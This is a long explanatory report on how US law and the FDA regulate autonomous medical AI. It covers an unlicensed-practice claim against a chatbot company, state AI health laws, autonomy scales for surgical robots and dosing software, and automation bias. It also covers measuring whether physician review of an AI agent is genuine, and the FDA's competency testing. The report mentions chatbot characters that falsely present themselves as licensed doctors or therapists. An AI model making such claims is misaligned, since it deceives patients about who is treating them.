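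Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, filed a notice listing conditions for any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that one condition is removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys. In early December, the company announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval.

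No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's claim. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, except those in which governments are enforcing their regulatory powers. A suit that seeks only to stop unlicensed practice seems to fit this exception well, but that isn't certain. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* describes a bankruptcy judge who chided New Jersey's attorney general for assuming that a different suit was exempt. If Character Technologies is sold, an order against it also might not bind the new owner.

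### Whether software can practise

Pennsylvania alleges in its complaint that Character Technologies practised medicine "through the use of its artificial intelligence system". This treats the company as the offender and the chatbot as its tool, so the state avoids the question of whether software can practise medicine. The approach is sensible because a court can't fine a chatbot or hold it in contempt. It also fits the statute, since "person" in Pennsylvania law normally includes a corporation.

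The approach works well for false claims of a licence. It is harder to apply to treatment, which in law involves someone exercising judgement about a patient. No employee of Character Technologies exercised any judgement about the investigator. A company could argue that nobody practised medicine, because its staff never considered the patient and its software is not a person. If courts accepted this, a business could escape the licensing laws by fully automating the work, which legislators presumably did not intend.

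Courts are more likely to ask whether the act would be medical practice if a human did it, and then look for the company responsible. Nevada's law on AI in mental health care takes roughly this approach. It bars companies from offering systems programmed to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a natural person provided it.

With the blood-pressure agent, the possible defendants are the developer that built the dosing function, the clinics that switched it on, and perhaps the physician who agreed to supervise it. The foundation model's developer is a less likely target if it sold a general tool and knew nothing of the clinical use. The clinics seem the most natural choice when the agent follows their protocol and treats their patients. The case against the dosing function's developer is stronger if it controls the protocol or deals with patients directly,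 as Character Technologies does with its users.

A victory for Pennsylvania would confirm only that a company may not let its chatbot claim a medical licence. The blood-pressure agent could accurately identify itself as software in every message and still be accused of treating patients, which is a separate charge.

### State laws written for AI

Legislatures have begun to pass laws that do not depend on the old definitions. Some concern what an AI system claims to be, some concern therapy, and some require a clinician to make a particular decision. A product that complies with one of these laws can still break another.

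California's AB 489 prohibits an AI system's advertising or functions from using terms or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care. Oregon bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, according to the National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). The companion-chatbot laws of twelve states, nine of which take effect in 2027, also commonly address misrepresentation of licensed services, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Clinics can easily comply with such laws by not giving their agent a name like "Nurse Amy" and by checking that it does not adopt a title in a long conversation.

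A disclaimer may not be enough to comply. Under New York's bill S7263A, chatbot operators could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, and could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill passed the state Senate on 26 May 2026 and went to the Assembly.

Laws on AI therapy go further by restricting the service even when nobody is deceived. Illinois lets therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work but bars it from making therapeutic decisions independently or conducting therapy with clients. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in November. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) had listed six states in October, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine.

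The counts differ partly because they use different categories. Moen, who writes for an app maker, included any law aimed at mental-health chatbots that was available from an official source, so the count can include laws like Utah's, which regulates such chatbots without banning them. A developer should therefore read each statute rather than rely on a list of "bans". California may also pass such a law. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a bill there that would let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. None of these laws is aimed at hypertension, but if a patient tells the blood-pressure agent that a new tablet has left them feeling hopeless, the agent should pass the conversation to a clinician instead of offering counselling.

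California's SB 1120 requires a licensed professional, rather than AI, to make a health plan's final decision to delay, deny or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law applies to insurers, so it does not stop a clinic's AI agent from changing a dose. Another California law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about their care, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. According to the legal publisher Chambers (2025), the provider must also document the review and any changes. This rule covers messages rather than treatment, but it is a better model than a general requirement for "human oversight" because an inspector can check whether the review took place.

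### Where the FDA's authority ends

The FDA's interest in software that works without a clinician has reopened the dispute over its authority. In August 2026, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts doubted the agency's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and feared confusion between regulators. "Competency" is an awkward word for a device regulator because state medical boards judge whether someone is competent to treat patients.

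Case law offers some support for these doubts. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court refused to read the federal statute on controlled drugs as giving the US attorney general broad power over medical practice, which states have traditionally regulated. Courts also no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so the FDA could not win just by offering a reasonable reading of its own powers.

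The FDA nevertheless has the better argument about the product. In *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014), physicians argued that their stem-cell procedure was the practice of medicine, so the agency could not regulate it. A federal appeals court held that the FDA could regulate the cell mixture as a drug. By the same reasoning, dosing software would stay under the device rules. Otherwise, software would escape federal review once it took over the most clinical work.

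The FDA's case is much weaker if it claims to decide who may treat patients. After the FDA authorises the software, a state could still require a licensed person to make the treatment decision. The company might argue that federal device law overrides the state's requirement, but it is uncertain how a court would rule. Until a court decides, a company needs both federal authorisation for the device and a lawful arrangement for its use in each state.

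### Prescription renewals by the blood-pressure agent

Whether the agent may renew a prescription depends mainly on what a physician has already decided.

| How the renewal happens | Federal prescription rule | State practice law |
|---|---|---|
| A physician authorised refills in advance, and the agent requests the next one | Met | Probably no practice by the agent |
| The agent drafts a new prescription, and a physician reviews and signs it | Met | Lawful; the physician is responsible |
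| A physician approves a written rule, and the agent applies it to each patient | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The agent decides, and no physician reviews the decision | Not met | Probably unlicensed practice by the clinic, the developer or both |

An agent that follows a physician's written rule is the hardest case because states often let nurses and pharmacists work from a physician's standing instructions. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, as published by FindLaw, lets a doctor be involved in another person's services in several ways, including by ordering them, supervising them or being immediately available. But the person providing those services is a health care practitioner or technician. A clinic that uses software instead would have to argue that the physician's rule had already decided every renewal and left the agent nothing to judge.

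Suppose the rule is to renew amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, for three months if the patient's average home reading is below 135 over 85 and the patient reports no new symptoms. Software can check the reading mechanically, but checking for symptoms can require interpretation. If a patient writes that their shoes feel tight, the agent must recognise that this could mean swollen ankles, a known side effect of the drug. The clinic would have a stronger case that the agent isn't practising medicine if it referred patients to a physician whenever they mentioned any change.

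If the system automatically attaches a physician's electronic signature to a prescription, no practitioner has actually decided to issue it. The pharmacist would see a normal prescription and probably fill it, and the physician could face discipline for lending a licence to the software.

Reviewing renewals properly takes little physician time. If each of the 10,000 patients needs a renewal every three months, the clinics handle about 3,300 a month. At a minute each, that is 56 hours, or roughly a third of one physician's working time. Reviewing everything the agent does would take ten physicians. The clinics should log how long each review takes, since a physician who approves 200 renewals in four minutes will struggle to convince a medical board that they made the decisions themselves.

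## Rating how much a system does on its own

Whether the blood-pressure agent may lawfully renew a prescription depends largely on how much it decides alone, so a regulator needs a way to rate autonomy. Robotics researchers rank surgical robots by level of autonomy. The FDA has suggested a grid for generative AI based on both autonomy and how much harm a wrong output could do.

### Six levels for surgical robots

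Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that engineers had defined levels of automation for cars but not for medical robots, and proposed these six:

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A surgical robot that reproduces the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or steadies the work while a human keeps continuous control | A robot with software limits on where an instrument can move |
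| 2: Task autonomy | Performs a specific task that a human starts | Stitching along a line that the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies, from which a human selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts itself |
| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
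| 5: Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a human | A "robotic surgeon", which in 2017 was science fiction |

At Level 5, and possibly Level 4, Yang and colleagues think that the robot is practising medicine as well as being a device.

Almost nothing on the US market comes close to that. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) screened nearly 38,000 database records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. It rated 42 of them (86%) at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3 and none higher. The paper's scale has no Level 0, so the da Vinci counts as Level 1 although it fits Level 0 on the original scale. The three Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical test data, including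 all three at Level 3.

Experts can rate the same kind of machine differently. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the machine cuts tissue in a programmed sequence while the surgeon only supervises. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at Level 3. The lower rating seems more faithful to the original scale, which reserves Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions. A laser that follows a surgeon's settings does not make such decisions.

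A robot's level is also a poor measure of its danger. The hair-transplant robot is at Level 3, while a da Vinci robot repairing a heart valve is at Level 1. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

Laboratory robots have done more on their own than the cleared ones. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a system that performed part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from dead pigs. It controlled a da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon normally operates. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot did the second of the operation's three main phases. It placed clips on the artery and the bile duct and then cut between them.

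The system has two AI models. Every three seconds, the first processes recent camera images and outputs an instruction in words, either the next step ("grab gallbladder") or a correction ("move right arm to the right"). The second turns that instruction and the current images into roughly two seconds of movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, both learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on tissue from 34 pigs. The team also staged small mistakes, such as a misaligned clipper, so the system would learn to recover from them.

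The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight test gallbladders without anyone correcting it, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a small comparison with one surgeon, it moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that they could intervene.

Eight successes are encouraging, but a robot that failed one operation in ten would still have a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The robot is hard to place on the ladder. It chose each step without approval, which goes beyond Level 2, but it never had to decide whether the gallbladder should come out.

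### Operations on living animals and people

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, moved on to live animals. They trained a system on 849 recordings of surgery performed on four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. A robot then tried to remove the appendix from four other live rabbits and succeeded in three. The surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the phase-recognition software failed with the camera used in these operations. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and Level 2 seems about right.

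Some reported robot surgeries involve no autonomy. Humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026, but surgeons were controlling the robots (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*).

Whether autonomous systems have operated on human patients depends on what counts as autonomous. Lasers and bone-milling robots have carried out programmed steps on people for years. As for systems that learn to operate from examples, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients, and none appears to have been published since. Software that changes doses needs no mechanical arm and works on living patients from its first day, so regulators are likely to face high autonomy in software before they face it in surgery.

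### The FDA's two-axis grid

The FDA's grid comes from its non-binding discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The FDA says the paper proposes no policy change and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The comment period closed on 19 October.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington says that could take years, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later. For now, developers can use the grid to think about risk, but it is not a rule.

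One axis shows how independently a function acts. It has four positions, as Crowell & Moring describes them:

1. *Non-directive information*, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
2. *Action-directing information*, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. *Action under a health professional's supervision*.
4. *Fully autonomous action*.

Actions in the last two positions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

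The other axis rates how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA's examples, several of which Innolitics reproduces, show why this second axis is needed. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, as does advising on a dose of long-acting insulin, even though the software only provides information in both cases. When software acts autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

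A function's ranking can also depend on who uses it. The FDA is considering whether to rate the same output as riskier when it goes to a patient, who may be unable to check it. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency raises a similar question about generalists doing a specialist's work. Measurements may also rank higher than their neutral wording suggests, because a physician usually cannot tell from a number whether the software calculated it correctly. For software that decides when a patient needs urgent care, the FDA would count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies, because sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

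The grid's main weakness is that nobody outside the FDA can be sure where a product belongs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but told the FDA that they give manufacturers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device. It also warned that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. This concern is fair, because if supervised action needed much less evidence than autonomous action, a company could add an "approve" button and claim the lower category. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the existing device classes or how much evidence each region would require.

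### Placing the blood-pressure agent

The grid covers only device functions, so it leaves out displaying readings, booking appointments and, usually, listing treatment options for a physician. The placements below are judgements, since the FDA has published no criteria for making them.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes one dose to a physician | Action-directing information | Moderate to severe |
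| Changes a dose after a physician approves it | Supervised action | Moderate to severe |
| Changes a dose by itself | Fully autonomous action | Moderate to severe |
| Decides by itself to order a blood test | Fully autonomous action | Limited for a needless test; severe if it omits an important one |
| Decides by itself to renew a prescription | Fully autonomous action | Usually limited; severe if the drug has become unsafe for the patient |
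| Warns a physician of a dangerously high reading | Action-directing information | Severe if it misses one; limited for a single false alarm |
| Tells a patient to take or skip a dose | Action-directing information | Moderate to severe, and the patient may be unable to check |

A function can therefore be more autonomous than another and still less dangerous. Ordering an unnecessary potassium test without asking anyone wastes a little blood and money. Telling a dizzy patient to take another tablet only provides information, but a patient who follows it might faint and break a hip.

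Neither axis measures how many patients one error can affect. A physician who misunderstands a dosing guideline harms some of their patients, but the same error in the agent could affect all 10,000 before anyone notices. A developer should record the number of patients exposed alongside the grid position, even though the FDA has not proposed this.

### Whether a supervising human makes a system safer

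Both scales treat human supervision as a safeguard. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains why by comparing the FDA's grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

This is true only if the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the agent is wrong in a fraction *e* of its actions. A reviewing physician catches a fraction *c* of those errors but also changes a fraction *w* of the correct actions to wrong ones. The error rate after review is

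*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

and review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

At one error per thousand actions, the agent makes 100 errors a month. If physicians catch half of them but wrongly overrule one correct action in a thousand, they remove 50 errors and add about 100, which leaves patients worse off. If the agent were wrong 5% of the time, the same physicians would remove 2,500 errors and add only about 95. Review is therefore most valuable when the system is mediocre, and can do harm when the system is very good. However, this calculation counts all errors equally, and a physician who reliably caught the few fatal ones might be worth having even if they introduced many minor ones.

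People sometimes catch only a small fraction of a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, who are the most likely to need the software's help, the figure dropped from about 80% to 20%.

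Physicians may also fail to benefit from software that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4 often didn't adopt its better answers, and their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources and about 92% for GPT-4 alone.

These results fit a wider pattern found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the humans were better alone and to reduce it when the AI was.

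In August 2026, JAMA published an argument against requiring a physician in every decision. The experiments partly support that position. If the software is more accurate than the physician at a narrow, well-tested task, requiring the physician's approval takes time and may lower the quality of care. It also limits how many patients a clinic can treat, and patients with high blood pressure are at risk if they go untreated.

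But the evidence does not yet justify removing physicians from treatment generally. The cases in Goh and colleagues' experiment included the relevant facts, while a real patient may forget to mention a new drug. The experiment also tested diagnosis rather than months of dose changes. An average score doesn't show how bad the worst answers are, and a physician with a lower average might still prevent fatal errors.

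Many of those involved still want a person in charge. Krieger told Science Friday that the aim was "always surgeon supervision", with the surgeon watching the robot do parts of an operation and stepping in if necessary. The Chamber argues that a risk rating should consider whether there is a human reviewer and how qualified that reviewer is. The American Medical Association views AI as a supporting tool, which also suggests keeping a physician involved. But none of these positions requires a physician to approve every action.

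Selective review is probably the best arrangement for the blood-pressure agent. If 5,000 of its 100,000 monthly actions are dose changes, reviewing each of those for five minutes would take about two and a half physicians, compared with ten to review every action for one minute. The clinics could audit a sample of the blood-test orders. They would still need a lawful prescriber for the renewals, whatever the experiments show about accuracy.

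Supervision may also get worse with time, because a supervisor who can no longer do the task is a poor safeguard. Yang and colleagues suggested that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills could decline as robots took over more tasks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of a similar decline in colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Physicians working without the AI after its introduction found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of procedures, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

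### Detecting supervision in name only

A physician can approve every dose at a clinic and still provide almost no supervision. Short review times are the easiest warning sign to measure. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the insurer's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, a physician would approve 200 renewals in four minutes. Cigna disputed the account.

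Override rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate might mean either that the physicians are not paying attention or that the agent is rarely wrong. To tell which, the clinic needs an independent estimate of the agent's error rate. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of proposed doses are wrong, while the physicians override only 0.1% of them all. Even if every override is justified, the physicians catch at most 5% of the errors.

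A high override rate doesn't guarantee careful review either. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant, and clinicians who routinely dismiss irrelevant alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

The most direct test is for the clinics to add a few plainly wrong doses to the queue each week, block them from reaching the pharmacy, and count how many the physicians approve. This measures *c* in the formula above, which neither review times nor override rates can do alone. The physicians should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

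A regulator could ask for these figures before accepting that a function is supervised. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA has noted that it may sometimes be right to evaluate the human and the AI as a team. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of robotic surgery, suggests that each automated function should come with a statement of its operating conditions, failure modes, handover plan and accountable supervisor. For the blood-pressure agent, that statement should also say how many actions each supervisor handles per hour, because a physician may review 12 dose changes an hour carefully but approve 300 as a formality.

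## Showing that a system is safe enough to release

A function's position on the FDA's grid indicates how much harm it could do, but the manufacturer still has to show that the function works. The evidence the FDA requires depends largely on whether a similar device is already on the market.

A 510(k) applicant names an existing device, called the *predicate*, and must show that the new device has the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Many applicants do this without a clinical trial. A new type of device has no predicate, so the law puts it in the highest risk class by default. The De Novo route lets the manufacturer argue that the risk is low or moderate and that specific rules can control it. If the FDA agrees, it writes those rules, called *special controls*, and later products can use the device as their predicate.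 For premarket approval, the manufacturer must show that its own product is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

Two diabetes products illustrate how much the route matters. IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease, went through De Novo with a trial of 900 people. UpDoc, which tells patients how much insulin to take, went through 510(k) without a clinical trial.

### IDx-DR and the De Novo route

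IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff in a primary care office take the photographs. The software then reports that it detected more than mild retinopathy, that it did not, or that the images are too poor to use.

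Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The system's operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took better images of the same patients, covering more of the retina, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's output. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the locked software and kept the results from the manufacturer until the data were final.

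The trial produced usable results for 819 people:

| | Readers found more than mild retinopathy | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected it | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect it | 25 | 556 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to get enough cases. Correcting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

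Both figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA in advance. However, the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that true sensitivity is above 85%. It was still a good result for a screening test. Earlier studies had put the sensitivity of ophthalmologists examining the eye directly at between 33% and 73%, and the software detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

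An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, missing 3% of cases, but in the clinic the system missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to novice photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, since the expert readers could examine parts of the retina that the software could not. Anyone who proposes to release a medical AI system on benchmark scores alone should be able to explain why its performance would not drop similarly in the clinic.

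The FDA attached conditions that now bind every later device of this type. They appear in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A manufacturer must test the device under the conditions in which people will use it, report a confidence interval for each measure of performance, and study how results vary with the operator and the camera. It must also provide a training programme, test whether the training works, and write a protocol stating which technical changes could affect safety.

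The FDA authorized IDx-DR only for use with one model of camera and in adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, according to the agency's decision record, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The label warns that the software does not check for glaucoma, and it instructs physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral. IDx-DR reads the photographs autonomously but does not decide on treatment.

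### UpDoc and the 510(k) route

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters a plan in a web portal that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do when blood sugar is too high or too low. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The software calculates the next dose from the plan and tells the patient what to take. The law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, explains that a large language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the doses.

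The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. Its database, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, lists the product under "Calculator, Drug Dose". The predicate was the d-Nav System, an older insulin-dosing product with the same intended use. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead submitted software documentation, a risk analysis, cybersecurity information and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous mistakes. The clearance also covers a plan for later changes, which must leave the fixed dosing logic in place.

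The FDA's summary refers only to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and never mentions a language model. It is the company that describes UpDoc as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model, as the law firm McGuireWoods notes. This may explain why a government spokesperson could say that the FDA had authorised no device using generative AI.

UpDoc shows that a product containing a language model can reach the market through the ordinary 510(k) route, without a clinical trial, if a clinician has already decided how to adjust the dose and conventional code carries out that decision. It also shows that software may give patients a series of dose instructions under one plan. The FDA's summary describes no step at which a clinician approves each instruction.

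The clearance does not show that the FDA would let a language model choose a treatment. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* rejects the label "LLM doctor" for this reason. The public record also doesn't show how well the conversation works. A fixed algorithm prevents the model from inventing a dose, but it can't correct a wrong input. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the algorithm may work correctly and still calculate a dose that is too high. The company may well have tested for this, since its software validation covered anticipated use scenarios, but the summary gives no error rate.

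The blood-pressure agent could follow UpDoc's design. A physician would write the rule for each patient, ordinary code would apply it, and the foundation model would only talk to the patient. Even then, the FDA would have to accept an insulin product as the predicate for one that adjusts blood-pressure drugs, which is far from certain. If the foundation model chose the dose, that difference would almost certainly raise new safety questions, and the maker would need De Novo authorisation or premarket approval.

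The nearest real product may be Cadence's algorithm, which adjusts blood-pressure drugs. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) lists it among four participants in TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets companies sell certain digital products while they collect evidence for a later application. Cadence has published little about its study design, so other developers can't use it as a model yet.

### Examining software like a clinician

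The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes a *competency assessment* for devices that use generative AI, inspired by the way physicians are trained and evaluated. Manufacturers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range of both may now be too large for this to be practical. Examiners likewise cannot test physicians on every patient they might meet, so they test a selection of skills and then observe the physicians at work.

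The software equivalent would test the finished device in two stages before release. In *benchmarking*, the manufacturer runs the device through large numbers of prepared tests without involving patients. In *clinical confirmation*, it checks the device in real or realistic care.

Innolitics lists the ten elements that the FDA proposes for benchmarking. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

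| Element | What the test looks for | Example for the blood-pressure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Timely escalation, without sending everyone to hospital | A patient mentions chest pain while reporting a reading |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and drift, without refusing legitimate requests | A patient pleads for sleeping pills |
| Handling uncertainty | No false confidence; referral to a clinician when needed | Two readings a minute apart differ by 40 points |
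| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, interactions and contraindications | A patient on lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, reports a pregnancy |
| Gathering information | Relevant follow-up questions before a conclusion | The agent asks about dizziness before raising a dose |
| Calculation | Correct doses and units; notice of implausible values | A patient types 1300 over 80 |
| Communication | Clear language that doesn't pressure the patient | The agent explains a dose change to someone who reads poorly |
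| Robustness | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded inputs | The same history in a different order leads to the same dose |
| Performance across groups | Similar accuracy across demographics, dialects and levels of literacy | A patient describes swollen ankles in a regional dialect |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, notice of tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The laboratory system rejects an order, and the agent must notice |

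Agentic competence is only one element of ten, but it matters most for a product that acts. Suppose the agent reads a measurement, checks the latest potassium result, chooses a dose, sends the prescription and informs the patient. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, about one sequence in 200 will contain a mistake. Separate tests of knowledge, calculation and communication could all give excellent results without revealing this error rate. A developer should therefore test whole sequences, including cases in which another program fails halfway through.

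The FDA would expect manufacturers to set their methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever judges the answers, whether a person or another language model, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. The agency also recognises that public benchmarks can be misleading, because the questions may have been in the foundation model's training data.

I would not carry the comparison with medical examinations too far.

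A physician who passes a pharmacology exam can almost certainly copy a number from one screen to another, so examiners don't need to check. A language model may pass the same exam and still copy the number incorrectly. Its success on a sample of tasks is therefore weaker evidence about untested tasks than a person's would be, and a benchmark for software needs to include basic tasks that nobody would think to test a doctor on.

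### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA describes five ways to check a device in real or realistic care, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. *Retrospective evaluation*: the manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. *Shadow deployment*: the device runs silently alongside normal care, and nobody acts on its output.
3. *Standardised patient interactions*: trained actors or representative users work through set scenarios.
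4. *Clinician adjudication*: independent clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. *Prospective study*: patients use the device under a research protocol, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice.

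Giese points out that the first two methods fail for conversational products. What a patient says next depends on what the device has just said, so developers can't test a new model on recorded conversations or by running it silently during live ones. Shadow deployment of the blood-pressure agent could test its dose choices based on home readings, but not its discussions of side effects. Even for doses, it would show only where the agent and the physicians disagreed. Adjudicators would have to decide who was right, and the test wouldn't show whether patients would have followed the agent's advice.

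The company Limbic combined several of these methods. Its product in the TEMPO pilot, Unpacked, is a voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone under clinicians' supervision. Giese describes a study in which 227 people with concerns such as low mood each had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model with Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. The models alone averaged 3.2 on a standard scale of therapists' competence. The models with Limbic's software averaged 4.5, which was also higher than the human therapists' average.

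These scores are impressive for the quality of a conversation, but they don't show that patients recovered, because the participants were volunteers who had a single session each. Limbic's tests of individual components are less reassuring. The component that detects risk of suicide or abuse had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 combines the share of risky messages that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the component would miss about three risky messages in ten. A system can therefore have a high average score for competence and still be weak at detecting rare, dangerous cases, though other safeguards and a supervising clinician may catch some of the messages it misses.

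### Whether the competency assessment is new

Device manufacturers already have to perform *verification*, which checks that a product meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks that it meets users' needs. Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation" and doubts that the new terms add clarity. She also thinks that acceptance criteria should come from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA should first have explained how to write those requirements for software whose output varies.

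Lenz is largely right about the structure, and Covington also finds no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. But the list of ten elements is still useful, because a manufacturer that validated a chatbot in the usual way might never have tested whether a pleading patient could persuade it to exceed its limits. The lack of acceptance criteria is the more serious problem, because a developer who knows that the agent must recognise danger still doesn't know whether recognising it 95% of the time is enough.

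The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes competing views on how to regulate these devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous testing but opposes broad claims of "competency", which it thinks imply human-like ability. It wants tests of defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and it wants industry and standards bodies to have a larger role in designing those tests. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough evidence.

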